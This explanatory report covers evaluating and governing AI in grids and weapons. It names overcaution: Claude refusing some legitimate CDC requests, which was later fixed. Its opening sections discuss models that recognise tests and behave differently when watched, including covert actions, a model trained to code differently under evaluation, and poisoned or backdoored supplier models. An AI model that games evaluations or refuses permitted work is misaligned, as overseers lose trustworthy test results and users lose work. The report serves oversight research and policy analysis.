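Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because the rule of three assumes that the system behaves in trials as it would in use, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently. More trials reduce the effect of chance, but they don't correct for this difference.

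In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of 413 test sessions and 333 real ones and asked which were which. They measured how likely a model was to rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing scores 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. A 2025 benchmark with different models and records found scores of up to 83%, and its best model was still worse at the task than people, according to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026).

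Small differences between models mean little here, because Li and colleagues found that the ranking could change depending on which AI system had produced the real sessions. They measured how well models can recognise a test when asked, but a model with this ability may not consider whether it is being tested while it works.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) therefore measures unprompted awareness separately, by counting how often a model mentions being tested in its reasoning or answers. The published rates vary widely:

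- Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming in 2025.
- For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training.
- For Claude Opus 4.7, it was about 9% in one alignment test, according to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026).

These figures come from different tests, so they don't show a decline. A low rate is also only weakly reassuring, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes this caveat about its own results and compares the rate in safety tests with the rate in real traffic. The two rates were similar for Beam, except in tests of attempts to get around its safeguards.

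It is less clear whether awareness changes behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which it had at most a small effect on the answers of openly available models. *The Evaluation Differential* describes training by OpenAI that reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, so they may have improved partly because they recognised the tests. Tests can also overstate bad behaviour. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it has detected that its actions have no consequences there.

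For the battery operator, shadow mode on an ordinary day is relatively safe from this problem, because the data are the same as in real use. Simulated emergencies are more vulnerable to it. Real emergencies are so rare that the model might mistake a real extreme storm for a test, and nobody knows how a future model would act on that mistake.

### What can supplement trials

Simulation lets engineers focus on the conditions in which disasters can happen. If disasters happen only in storms that come once in 20 years, a risk limit of 1 in 2,000 per year equals 1 in 100 per storm. The rule of three then requires 300 clean simulated storms instead of 6,000 clean years. The simulated storms must vary as real ones do, and the engineers must be right that no disaster can begin outside such storms. The dangerous case may also be one that nobody thought to simulate, as with the 1979 training tape.

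Conventional software can limit the possible harm, as the separate program in the N-1 example does by blocking unsafe switching. *Design for Validation* states the general principle that a system's reliability should not depend directly on quantities that nobody can measure accurately. A limiter follows this principle if its safety doesn't depend on the AI model's error rate. But it can't stop harm that its rules don't cover.

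Formal proof can make the limiter more trustworthy. Engineers describe a program mathematically and prove that it has some property, such as never sending a battery more than 10 MW. A proof covers every possible input, which no number of trials can do. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof can contain errors, and that it applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. The tools had improved by 2011, but Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. For a frontier model running a grid, engineers would first need a complete mathematical description of a good decision, which nobody has.

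Interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings, might reveal problems that trials cannot, such as a model that behaves well only in tests. Researchers have found signals of evaluation awareness inside an openly available model, and others have shown that altering such signals can change its behaviour. *A Model Organism* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write code differently when it was being tested, then reduced the difference by shifting its internal state towards the one it has in real use. But they knew what to look for because they had trained the behaviour themselves. *Xeno-Interpretability* argues that evaluation awareness may be several loosely related phenomena, so a detector for one could miss the others. Utilities also usually can't inspect the internal workings of a supplier's closed model. For now, interpretability can uncover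 some faults, but it cannot supply a failure rate or show that no faults remain.

### How bounding the harm reduces the evidence needed

The break-even condition and the rule of three combine into one formula. The added yearly risk has to stay below b / L (the yearly benefit divided by the loss in a disaster), and a clean record of n system-years shows that it is below 3 / n. The record is therefore long enough when

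n > 3 × L / b.

The evidence needed grows in proportion to the worst loss. This table gives the clean system-years required for full delegation ($50 million a year in the earlier example) and for the step from advising to acting alone ($5 million).

| Worst possible loss | Benefit of $50 million a year | Benefit of $5 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| $1 billion | 60 | 600 |
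| $100 million | 6 | 60 |

Capping the loss at $1 billion reduces the evidence needed a hundredfold. Even if the cap halved the $50 million benefit by blocking useful actions, 120 system-years of testing would be enough, and 40 utilities could collect that in three years. No realistic testing program could collect the 60,000 system-years in the top row.

The larger disaster is still possible if the cap fails, so the limiter must be tested separately. Suppose the AI system requests a disastrous action at most once in two years, and the limiter lets through at most 1 in 1,000 such requests. The chance of disaster is then at most 1 in 2,000 a year. To establish each limit with 95% confidence, the utility needs about six system-years without a disastrous request and about 3,000 test requests that the limiter blocks, which engineers can send in an afternoon. Confidence that both limits hold is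 then at least 90%.

The multiplication is the weak point because it assumes that the limiter fails independently of the AI system. If 1% of the disastrous requests come from false data that also cause the limiter to fail, the yearly chance of disaster rises to at least 1 in 200, ten times the limit. UK nuclear guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cite were cautious about software for a similar reason. Designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence, so a plant that needed more safety had to get it from separate protection.

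### Risk thresholds for nuclear command

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, want to apply methods from civil nuclear power to nuclear command. They argue that a promise to keep a human in the loop can create a false sense of security, because it doesn't show how likely an accidental launch is. They would have countries agree on a maximum probability, such as 1 in 10 million a year, and let each decide how to stay below it.

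There is a precedent. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark under which a reactor should have less than a 1-in-a-million chance per year of a large radioactive release. Engineers estimate such a chance with an event tree, which starts from one fault and follows each safeguard that might stop it. Saltini and Pan suggest a tree that begins with an AI system producing a false threat. In this version the numbers are invented:

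1. The AI system reports a false attack once in ten years.
2. The other sensors fail to contradict it 1 time in 1,000.
3. Officers then fail to catch the error 1 time in 100.
4. The president orders a launch 1 time in 10.

Multiplying these gives 1 in 10 million a year, which is right at the limit. But each number has to describe what happens after the earlier safeguards have failed. Officers who see that the other sensors agree might believe the warning half the time. The chance of an accidental launch would then be 1 in 200,000 a year, fifty times the limit.

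The obvious objection is that nobody can estimate these probabilities. By the rule of three, a direct demonstration would need 30 million years without a failure. Even if all nine nuclear-armed states had possessed their weapons since 1945, their combined experience would be only about 730 years. Reactor engineers can use failure records for pumps and valves, but there is no comparable record of AI systems fabricating reports of missile attacks. Drills could test the officers, but officers usually know when they are in a drill, so evaluation awareness is a problem in testing people as well as AI systems.

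Some safety engineers reject such figures for any design fault. Littlewood and Strigini describe respected colleagues who think the figures tempt people to delude themselves. Guidance for airliners set no numerical limits on software errors because no available method gave trustworthy results. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, also recognises that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate statistically.

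Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it, and that a calculation is useful even if it reveals weak grounds for confidence. Saltini and Pan accept that reliable figures may be impossible to obtain and that the method handles human and organisational failures poorly, so they would keep layers of separate safeguards. They still think the attempt would be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

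The objection rules out using the threshold to approve a system, because a government could reach 1 in 10 million by adjusting a few guesses. It is a much weaker objection to rejecting systems that miss the threshold. If the AI system in the example produced ten false attacks during a ten-year simulation, the risk at its first branch would be about ten times higher than assumed, and the configuration would miss the threshold unless another safeguard improved by the same factor.

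## Who decides what AI may do in weapons?

A risk threshold keeps a weapon out of service only if someone has the power to reject weapons that fail to meet it. In the United States, three groups have claimed some of that power over military AI. The Pentagon writes rules for itself, Congress can turn rules into law, and the companies that build the models can attach conditions to their use. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought in two federal courts over Anthropic's conditions.

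### The Pentagon's own rules

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes weapons with a human on the loop, who can monitor the weapon and stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself to a tank chosen by a soldier is semi-autonomous, while a drone that patrols a valley and attacks any tank it recognises is autonomous, even if both use the same software to recognise tanks.

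The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it never defines "appropriate". American diplomats said at UN talks in 2018 that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that judgment doesn't require manual control. A commander could therefore exercise judgment by choosing the valley, the hour and the type of target, without seeing any of the tanks before the drone attacks them. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, although people often assume it does.

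There is a case for leaving the term undefined. A warship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile over empty sea, while a drone hunting vehicles near a town may have several minutes and civilians below it. A definition strict enough for the town could keep the ship from defending itself in time. But it is hard to prove that anyone has broken an undefined requirement. If the drone in the valley destroyed a tractor, no one could show that the commander had exercised less judgment than the requirement demanded.

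The directive is more specific about who must approve a weapon. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. A second review takes place before the armed forces field it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the research official. These officials are outside the project, like the safety board on the battery ladder, but they belong to the organisation that wants the weapon.

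Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect bases, ships or vehicles with people inside from fast or massed attacks, if they target objects such as missiles
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles, again only against objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming a radar

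The exemptions for defence make sense because they cover fast tasks that armed forces have decades of experience with. It is more worrying that the deputy secretary can waive the senior review, though not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. Urgent need is most likely in a war, when a new weapon may have had the least testing and the officials asking for it are under the most pressure.

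The testing requirements apply even to weapons exempt from the senior review. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or prompt an operator for more input. If its software changes, including through machine learning, engineers must check that its safety features still work. The directive sets no maximum failure rate, so officials have to decide how much testing is enough, which is statistically difficult.

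The directive also covers only weapons, so software that recommends targets to an officer needs no senior review unless it is part of a weapon. A program that proposes 100 targets a day for an officer to approve could influence more attacks than an autonomous drone, and automation bias makes the officer's approval a weak safeguard.

The 2023 version of the directive was still in force in the summer of 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but the Pentagon's attitude to limits set by others had changed. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. His memo did not change the directive, but it removed the suppliers' restrictions that might have reinforced it. A future secretary could also weaken the directive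 without Congress's approval. A 2023 law requires only that the Pentagon notify Congress of any change within 30 days.

Britain has a similar principle, but its assessment rules cover more systems. The defence ministry's 2022 AI policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean live supervision or limits that people set in advance, so the phrase is about as flexible as the American one. The ministry's 2024 rulebook, JSP 936, covers AI across defence. It requires teams to assess a system's ethical risks throughout its life and makes a senior officer in each major organisation responsible for AI. The target-recommending program would therefore need an ethical risk assessment in Britain, even though it could avoid senior review in America. Like the American directive, the British rules are internal policy that the ministry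 can rewrite.

### What Congress has enacted

Congress can make a rule that no secretary can cancel, but its main law on AI and nuclear weapons is weak. Section 1638 of the 2025 defense authorization act is a statement of policy, with no inspections or penalties, that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. The policy covers how the weapons function, how crews validate orders, and the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action.

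The section also focuses on the last steps of the nuclear process, so it does little about an AI system that gives the president a false warning. It might not rule out the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin proposed, because the president would have chosen the response in advance and launch crews could still turn their keys by hand when the system authorised a launch.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved much more detailed rules in June 2026, as part of its defence bill for 2027. The text keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds features a weapon must have. People must be able to supervise the weapon, intervene or stop it, and take manual control if it fails. The weapon must also give them enough data to monitor it and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The bill would also write the directive's review process into law.

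These requirements are easier to check than "appropriate" judgment, because an inspector can see whether a weapon has a stop button. But the button is useful only if the operator has time to decide whether to press it. Suppose 60 drones each choose a target within 30 seconds, and one operator needs 10 seconds to check a target. The operator could check only three of the 60 choices in that time. Unless the armed forces added operators or made the drones wait, the other 57 would go unchecked, and the swarm would still satisfy a simple requirement for supervision.

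The record-keeping requirement has a similar weakness. A weapon can save its camera images, its confidence in each target and its software version, which would help investigators reconstruct a mistake. But because large learned models are opaque, the records might show what the weapon detected and did without showing the "logic" that connected the two.

The bill would also create an incident repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be one of the bill's most useful parts. If 50 units each see one strange event in a year, each may dismiss it as a quirk, while an analyst with all 50 reports could find a common flaw. But units may hide faults if a report could take a weapon their commander wants out of service.

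The committee's bill would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". A bipartisan group in Congress had sought such a ban in 2023. But the committee didn't include a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill on 2 June. An AI system could therefore still help choose the targets in the options a president sees. Supporters of the narrower text could argue that a targeting ban might also prohibit useful planning software. Still, the committee's bill wouldn't prevent an AI system from leaving the least destructive option out of its recommendation.

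Most of the AI text follows a bill that Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced on 8 June. The Republican majority accepted it within days. The text also takes substantial parts from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin had their own proposals. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee's version is less specific about protecting Americans from surveillance than the other Democratic bills are.

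The committee also wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. That can be consistent with strict conditions only if someone has the resources to test all the new systems. The bill gives this job to the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If the number of AI systems doubled after such a cut, the office would have a sixth as much money per system. A reorganisation in 2025 had already cut its staff by about half.

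None of these Senate provisions was law at the start of December 2026. The House passed its own defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, but the Senate failed to open debate on the committee's version, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *Defense Readout* (2026). Staff of the two armed services committees have been negotiating a compromise. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* described the talks in early December as in their final stretch and said party leaders were reportedly considering combining the bill with must-pass government funding.

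Negotiators could still drop or weaken the AI rules. If Congress passes nothing by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the work starts again under Democratic control. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, so the proposals would probably return, but a year's delay matters because the armed forces are already buying these weapons.

### Anthropic's two conditions

Anthropic tried to limit military use of its model, Claude, by contract. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's military terms permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary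 Judgment* (2026).

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, a promise to obey the law would not prevent some of the uses that worried him most.

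Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it did not, he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the label would imply that Claude is a danger to national security, while using the Act would imply that it is essential.

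Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. In early March he designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

### The case against a supplier's restrictions

The Pentagon's spokesman had said in February that the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The two sides therefore disagreed less about what Claude should do than about who could forbid particular uses. The Pentagon argues that elected leaders, unlike a company's chief executive, answer to voters for military decisions.

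*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the Pentagon on practical grounds, arguing that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to their two conditions, but that the Pentagon would have to call the company for each one. Such a call would be useless if drones were 90 seconds from a base.

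A model can also refuse a legitimate task because of its training. In 2025 Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests bad intent. But a soldier under attack might not be able to wait for a fix the way a disease researcher can.

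Other parts of the Pentagon's case were much weaker. Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. According to evidence the government did not rebut, Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model on the Pentagon's systems. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which cloud companies and the Pentagon test before use.

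The government later shifted to the concern that Anthropic might supply a new version that it had deliberately "poisoned". This is less far-fetched, since an attacker or a supplier could hide a flaw that ordinary testing would miss. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other black-box models, so the concern applies to every supplier. The fear is also hard to believe because Michael emailed Amodei about the contract on 4 March, the day after the designation, to say "we are very close here".

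The practical argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy a different model, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. But the argument does not explain why a company that makes aircraft parts should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department, which is what Hegseth's announcement implied.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled for the company. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had misapplied the law behind one of the designations.

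On 25 September, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined him and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the law in her case, because the two laws define a supply chain risk differently.

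| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might create the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What might they do? | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes, as Lin read the law | No, as the majority read the law |
| Result for Anthropic | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

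Lin read Section 3252 as a law against covert attacks, under which a company that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary, however stubborn it is. The D.C. Circuit majority read "otherwise manipulate" in Section 4713 to include arranging, operating or controlling a product, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic had acknowledged building restrictions into Claude that prevent it from doing certain tasks. The majority considered this enough to count as manipulation, even if Anthropic's intentions were noble and it could not access the model after delivery.

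Both rulings can stand because they were made under different laws, but the courts disagreed about more than definitions. Lin concluded that the government was retaliating against Anthropic's speech. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority thought the designation resulted from the company's refusal of one contract term, not from its advocacy. In both cases the Pentagon had skipped required procedures. Lin thought this might have affected the outcome, while the majority called it harmless.

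Together, the rulings let the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it, but not forbid contractors from using Claude elsewhere. Other federal agencies can still use Anthropic's products. According to Mondaq, contractors do not have to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, with all its judges if necessary. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and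 the court had not announced a decision by then.

If the September ruling stands, it could affect companies well beyond Anthropic. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. On the majority's reading, such training could count as manipulation whenever the Pentagon considered the refused task legitimate. Anthropic argues that the law would then presumptively cover every government contractor. The Pentagon would still have to decide that a particular supplier was a risk, so developers that accept its terms face little risk for now. But they would have a reason not to add restrictions later.

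The judges' concern about unpredictability also supports Anthropic's caution. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Pentagon can't rely on Claude to choose whom to kill if it can't rely on the model to obey a lawful order, and removing a contractual ban would not make Claude more predictable.

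### What a developer can enforce

Anthropic's two conditions were weaker than the size of the dispute suggests, because they existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. The monitoring software in the military version recorded risk scores, but the company could not read them and the software could not block anything. The evidence that Anthropic couldn't sabotage a military operation also shows that it couldn't detect a breach of its own terms. It would have had to learn of one from a whistleblower, a journalist or the Pentagon.

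A developer has stronger options, but each has a drawback. It can train the model to refuse certain tasks, which works even if the developer can't see the customer's prompts, but the D.C. Circuit treated this practice as a security risk. It can run the model on its own computers and filter requests, but an armed force may not want a supplier to see its operations or be able to interrupt them. It can also refuse to sell, which is certain to keep its own model out of a weapon but does nothing about its competitors' models.

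Anthropic's competitors have mostly become more willing to supply armed forces. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its public policy in January 2024. Meta opened its downloadable Llama models to US national security agencies that November, and in February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

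OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI says the agreement allows its models to be used for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This condition is only as strict as those rules. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each target, and if the Pentagon relaxed the directive, OpenAI's condition would become looser too.

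OpenAI also said it would run its models in the cloud with its own safeguards. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. OpenAI had just won the business he had lost, so his judgment deserves some caution. In principle, a developer that operates its own filters can enforce more restrictions than a developer that hands over the model and relies on a contract. Outsiders cannot judge how much OpenAI's filters would block, because neither party has published the full agreement or any tests of the filters under military conditions.

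### Four uses of AI under three sets of limits

The table applies the directive, the Senate text and Anthropic's former military terms to four uses. The Senate text is only a proposal, and some entries depend on how officials or courts would interpret the wording.

| Use | Directive 3000.09 | Senate text for 2027 | Anthropic's military terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones select and attack enemy soldiers by themselves. | Permits them after senior review, which the deputy secretary can waive in urgent cases. | Permits them if people can supervise and stop them. | Prohibit this. |
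| Software recommends targets, and an officer approves each attack. | Usually does not apply. | Permits it, probably with records of how the software chose the targets. | Permit this. |
| An AI system advises the president to launch nuclear weapons. | Does not apply. | Permits it. | Contain no specific ban. |
| An AI system decides to launch nuclear weapons. | Has no special rule for nuclear weapons. | Prohibits it. | Appear to prohibit this as lethal autonomous warfare. |

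Anthropic's terms are the strictest on the drones, but the Pentagon avoided them by switching suppliers. An act of Congress would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought. Congress would still depend on the Pentagon for most of its information, because the tests, targets and incident reports would often be secret. Congress can demand classified briefings and withhold money, but only if its members know what to ask for.

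All three sets of limits are weakest where AI advises and a person decides. Gillibrand's bill would have closed part of this gap by keeping AI out of nuclear targeting. For the rest, Congress could require that officers receive the original evidence along with an AI system's recommendation, and that they have enough time to examine that evidence. Inspectors could check that both requirements are met during an exercise without interpreting the model.

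## Which rules limit AI in civil infrastructure?

Outside inspectors already audit American power companies, and regulators can fine companies that break the rules. An AI agent in a control room is therefore subject to some law even where there is no law about AI. How strict that law is depends on the country, the voltage of the line and who owns the computer the agent runs on.

In a hypothetical case, a utility builds an agent on a frontier model and gives it a login that lets it open the breakers on transmission lines. The model runs in its supplier's data centre. The utility tells the agent to clear overloads at low cost and doesn't require approval for its actions. The agent opens the direct line to the city in the N-1 example. Twenty minutes later, one of the two detours fails, the other disconnects, and the city loses power.

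### American reliability standards

In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the bulk power system, and a federal commission approves them. The standards apply to companies that own or run large power plants and lines of roughly 100 kilovolts and above. Regional bodies audit transmission operators at least every three years, and fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. The standards don't cover most local distribution networks, which state regulators oversee.

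NERC's cybersecurity standards, known as CIP for "critical infrastructure protection", became mandatory in 2008, long before AI agents. They cover devices whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes, which includes any computer that can open transmission breakers. How much a utility must do depends on how important the equipment is. For an important control centre, the utility must put the computer inside a protected network, restrict physical access, check the background of everyone who can log in, and assess the supplier's security. At the most important sites, it must also test software changes before making them. Once the system is running, the utility must keep logs and report attacks.

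None of these duties concerns the quality of the agent's decisions, so a utility could fulfil them all and still have an agent that opens the wrong line. But it would struggle to fulfil them with a model in a supplier's data centre, because it would have to extend the same protections to the supplier's servers and staff. The utility could mostly avoid this problem by downloading an open model and running it in its own control centre.

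Another NERC standard, PRC-012, comes closer to requiring a review of the agent itself. It applies to remedial action schemes, which detect certain conditions on the grid and respond automatically, for instance by disconnecting a power plant. A utility can't switch on a new scheme until its reliability coordinator, the organisation that oversees the grid across a wide region, has reviewed and approved it. The review covers what would happen if the scheme operated by mistake. An agent able to open the direct line at any time would probably fail that review.

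A utility could argue that PRC-012, NERC's standard for remedial action schemes, doesn't apply to an AI agent. NERC defines these schemes as responding to "predetermined" conditions, while an agent judges each situation as it arises. The engineers who wrote the definition had conventional schemes in mind, but it would be perverse if a system escaped review because it was less predictable. NERC could remove the doubt by amending the definition.

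Another standard requires certified human operators to staff the control room. They don't have to approve each switching action, so this requirement would not by itself make the agent unlawful.

### What the December 2025 guidance asks for

The guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC addresses AI much more directly, but it is not binding. The agencies "encourage" owners and operators to follow it, and they do not inspect for compliance or impose fines.

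The warning that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions concerns physical safety, so it doesn't cover every decision in a power company. A model could still help plan maintenance. But safety decisions are hard to separate from other decisions. The utility asked the breaker agent to save money, and the agent made a safety decision in the process.

The agencies' separate advice to "limit" active control without a human in the loop is also weaker than a ban, because a utility could say it had followed the advice if it limited the agent to 30 breakers.

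Before buying an AI system, owners should ask whether an established technology would do the job. The agencies illustrate this with a fictional system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. It is meant to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and the risk they list is replacing a part too early. A comparable assessment of the breaker agent would have to list a blackout as a risk.

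CISA and ASD's ACSC also tell owners to demand contracts that disclose any AI in a product and let the operator disable it. Suppliers should also have to warn customers if they find that the AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately. These terms matter because some industrial devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection, so a utility could acquire AI in its substations without deciding to.

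Employees can also bring AI in without permission, whatever the guidance recommends. Thapa and colleagues call this "shadow AI", and their examples include using public AI tools for troubleshooting and operational decisions. An engineer who asks a chatbot which breaker to open bypasses the utility's approval process. Thapa and colleagues also find that existing frameworks give operators little help with old equipment, models that a supplier controls, and tasks where safety depends on timing.

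### Which European date applies?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding and covers civil uses of AI but not military systems. Its strictest general duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to **2 December 2027** for AI in infrastructure, such as a system that helps run an electricity grid. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and pressure equipment, they start on 2 August 2028. That later date may apply to a regulated product that a utility buys with AI inside.

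Many systems will remain exempt for some time after both dates. A high-risk system already in use before its date is exempt until its design changes significantly. If the supplier lawfully sells one unit before December 2027, it can keep selling units of the same type and model afterwards under the same exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

This gives suppliers a reason to sell a first unit in November 2027. It may also discourage improvements. If replacing the underlying frontier model counts as a significant change, a utility could keep its exemption by staying with an old model.

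### Is the breaker agent high-risk?

*Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, explains the Act's infrastructure category. It describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". A fire alarm fits this description, but an agent that switches lines to save money does not, even though it can do more damage.

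The 2026 amendments support a broader reading. They exclude AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as optimising performance, but they treat a system as a safety component, whatever its purpose, if its failure would endanger health and safety. Calling the breaker agent a cost-saving tool should therefore not exempt it.

The Commission's draft guidelines are narrower. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a system is high-risk under them only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. The operator must also be a "critical entity", meaning its government has designated it under a separate EU law. An agent that is high-risk at a designated utility would therefore fall outside this category at a small, undesignated one. The guidelines were open for consultation until 23 June 2026, before the amendments became law, and the law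 prevails where the two conflict.

Examples from the draft in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* show how much depends on whether a system acts:

| AI system | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts traffic lights in response to traffic | Yes | It directly affects road safety. |
| Finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports critical functions. |
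| Warns a grid control centre of a likely outage | No | It doesn't act by itself and is one precaution among several. |
| Forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes | No | It has no direct link to the potential harm. |

No example covers an AI system that opens breakers, but the traffic lights are the closest match. The line between the other examples is harder to defend. The Commission also classes a system that finds anomalies in grid data for an operator to check as not high-risk, and that system is very similar to the one in the second row. It excludes imbalance forecasts too, although it accepts that a bad one could affect grid stability and lead to a malfunction in the electricity supply. Excluding them makes sense if people check the forecasts, but assuming they will is risky because of automation bias.

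### What the EU would require

The Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The hypothetical utility is both, because it built the agent for itself. It would have to manage risks, document the design, set up automatic logging, and show that the system is accurate and secure. It would then certify its own compliance, because infrastructure systems in this category don't need an outside assessor.

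The human-oversight duty also applies to the system's design. People must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The Act doesn't require a person to approve each action, so a human on the loop can be enough. But a stop button is little use when a breaker opens in a fraction of a second, and a regulator could reasonably conclude that effective oversight of this agent requires approval in advance. The Act leaves that judgment first to the provider and later to regulators and courts.

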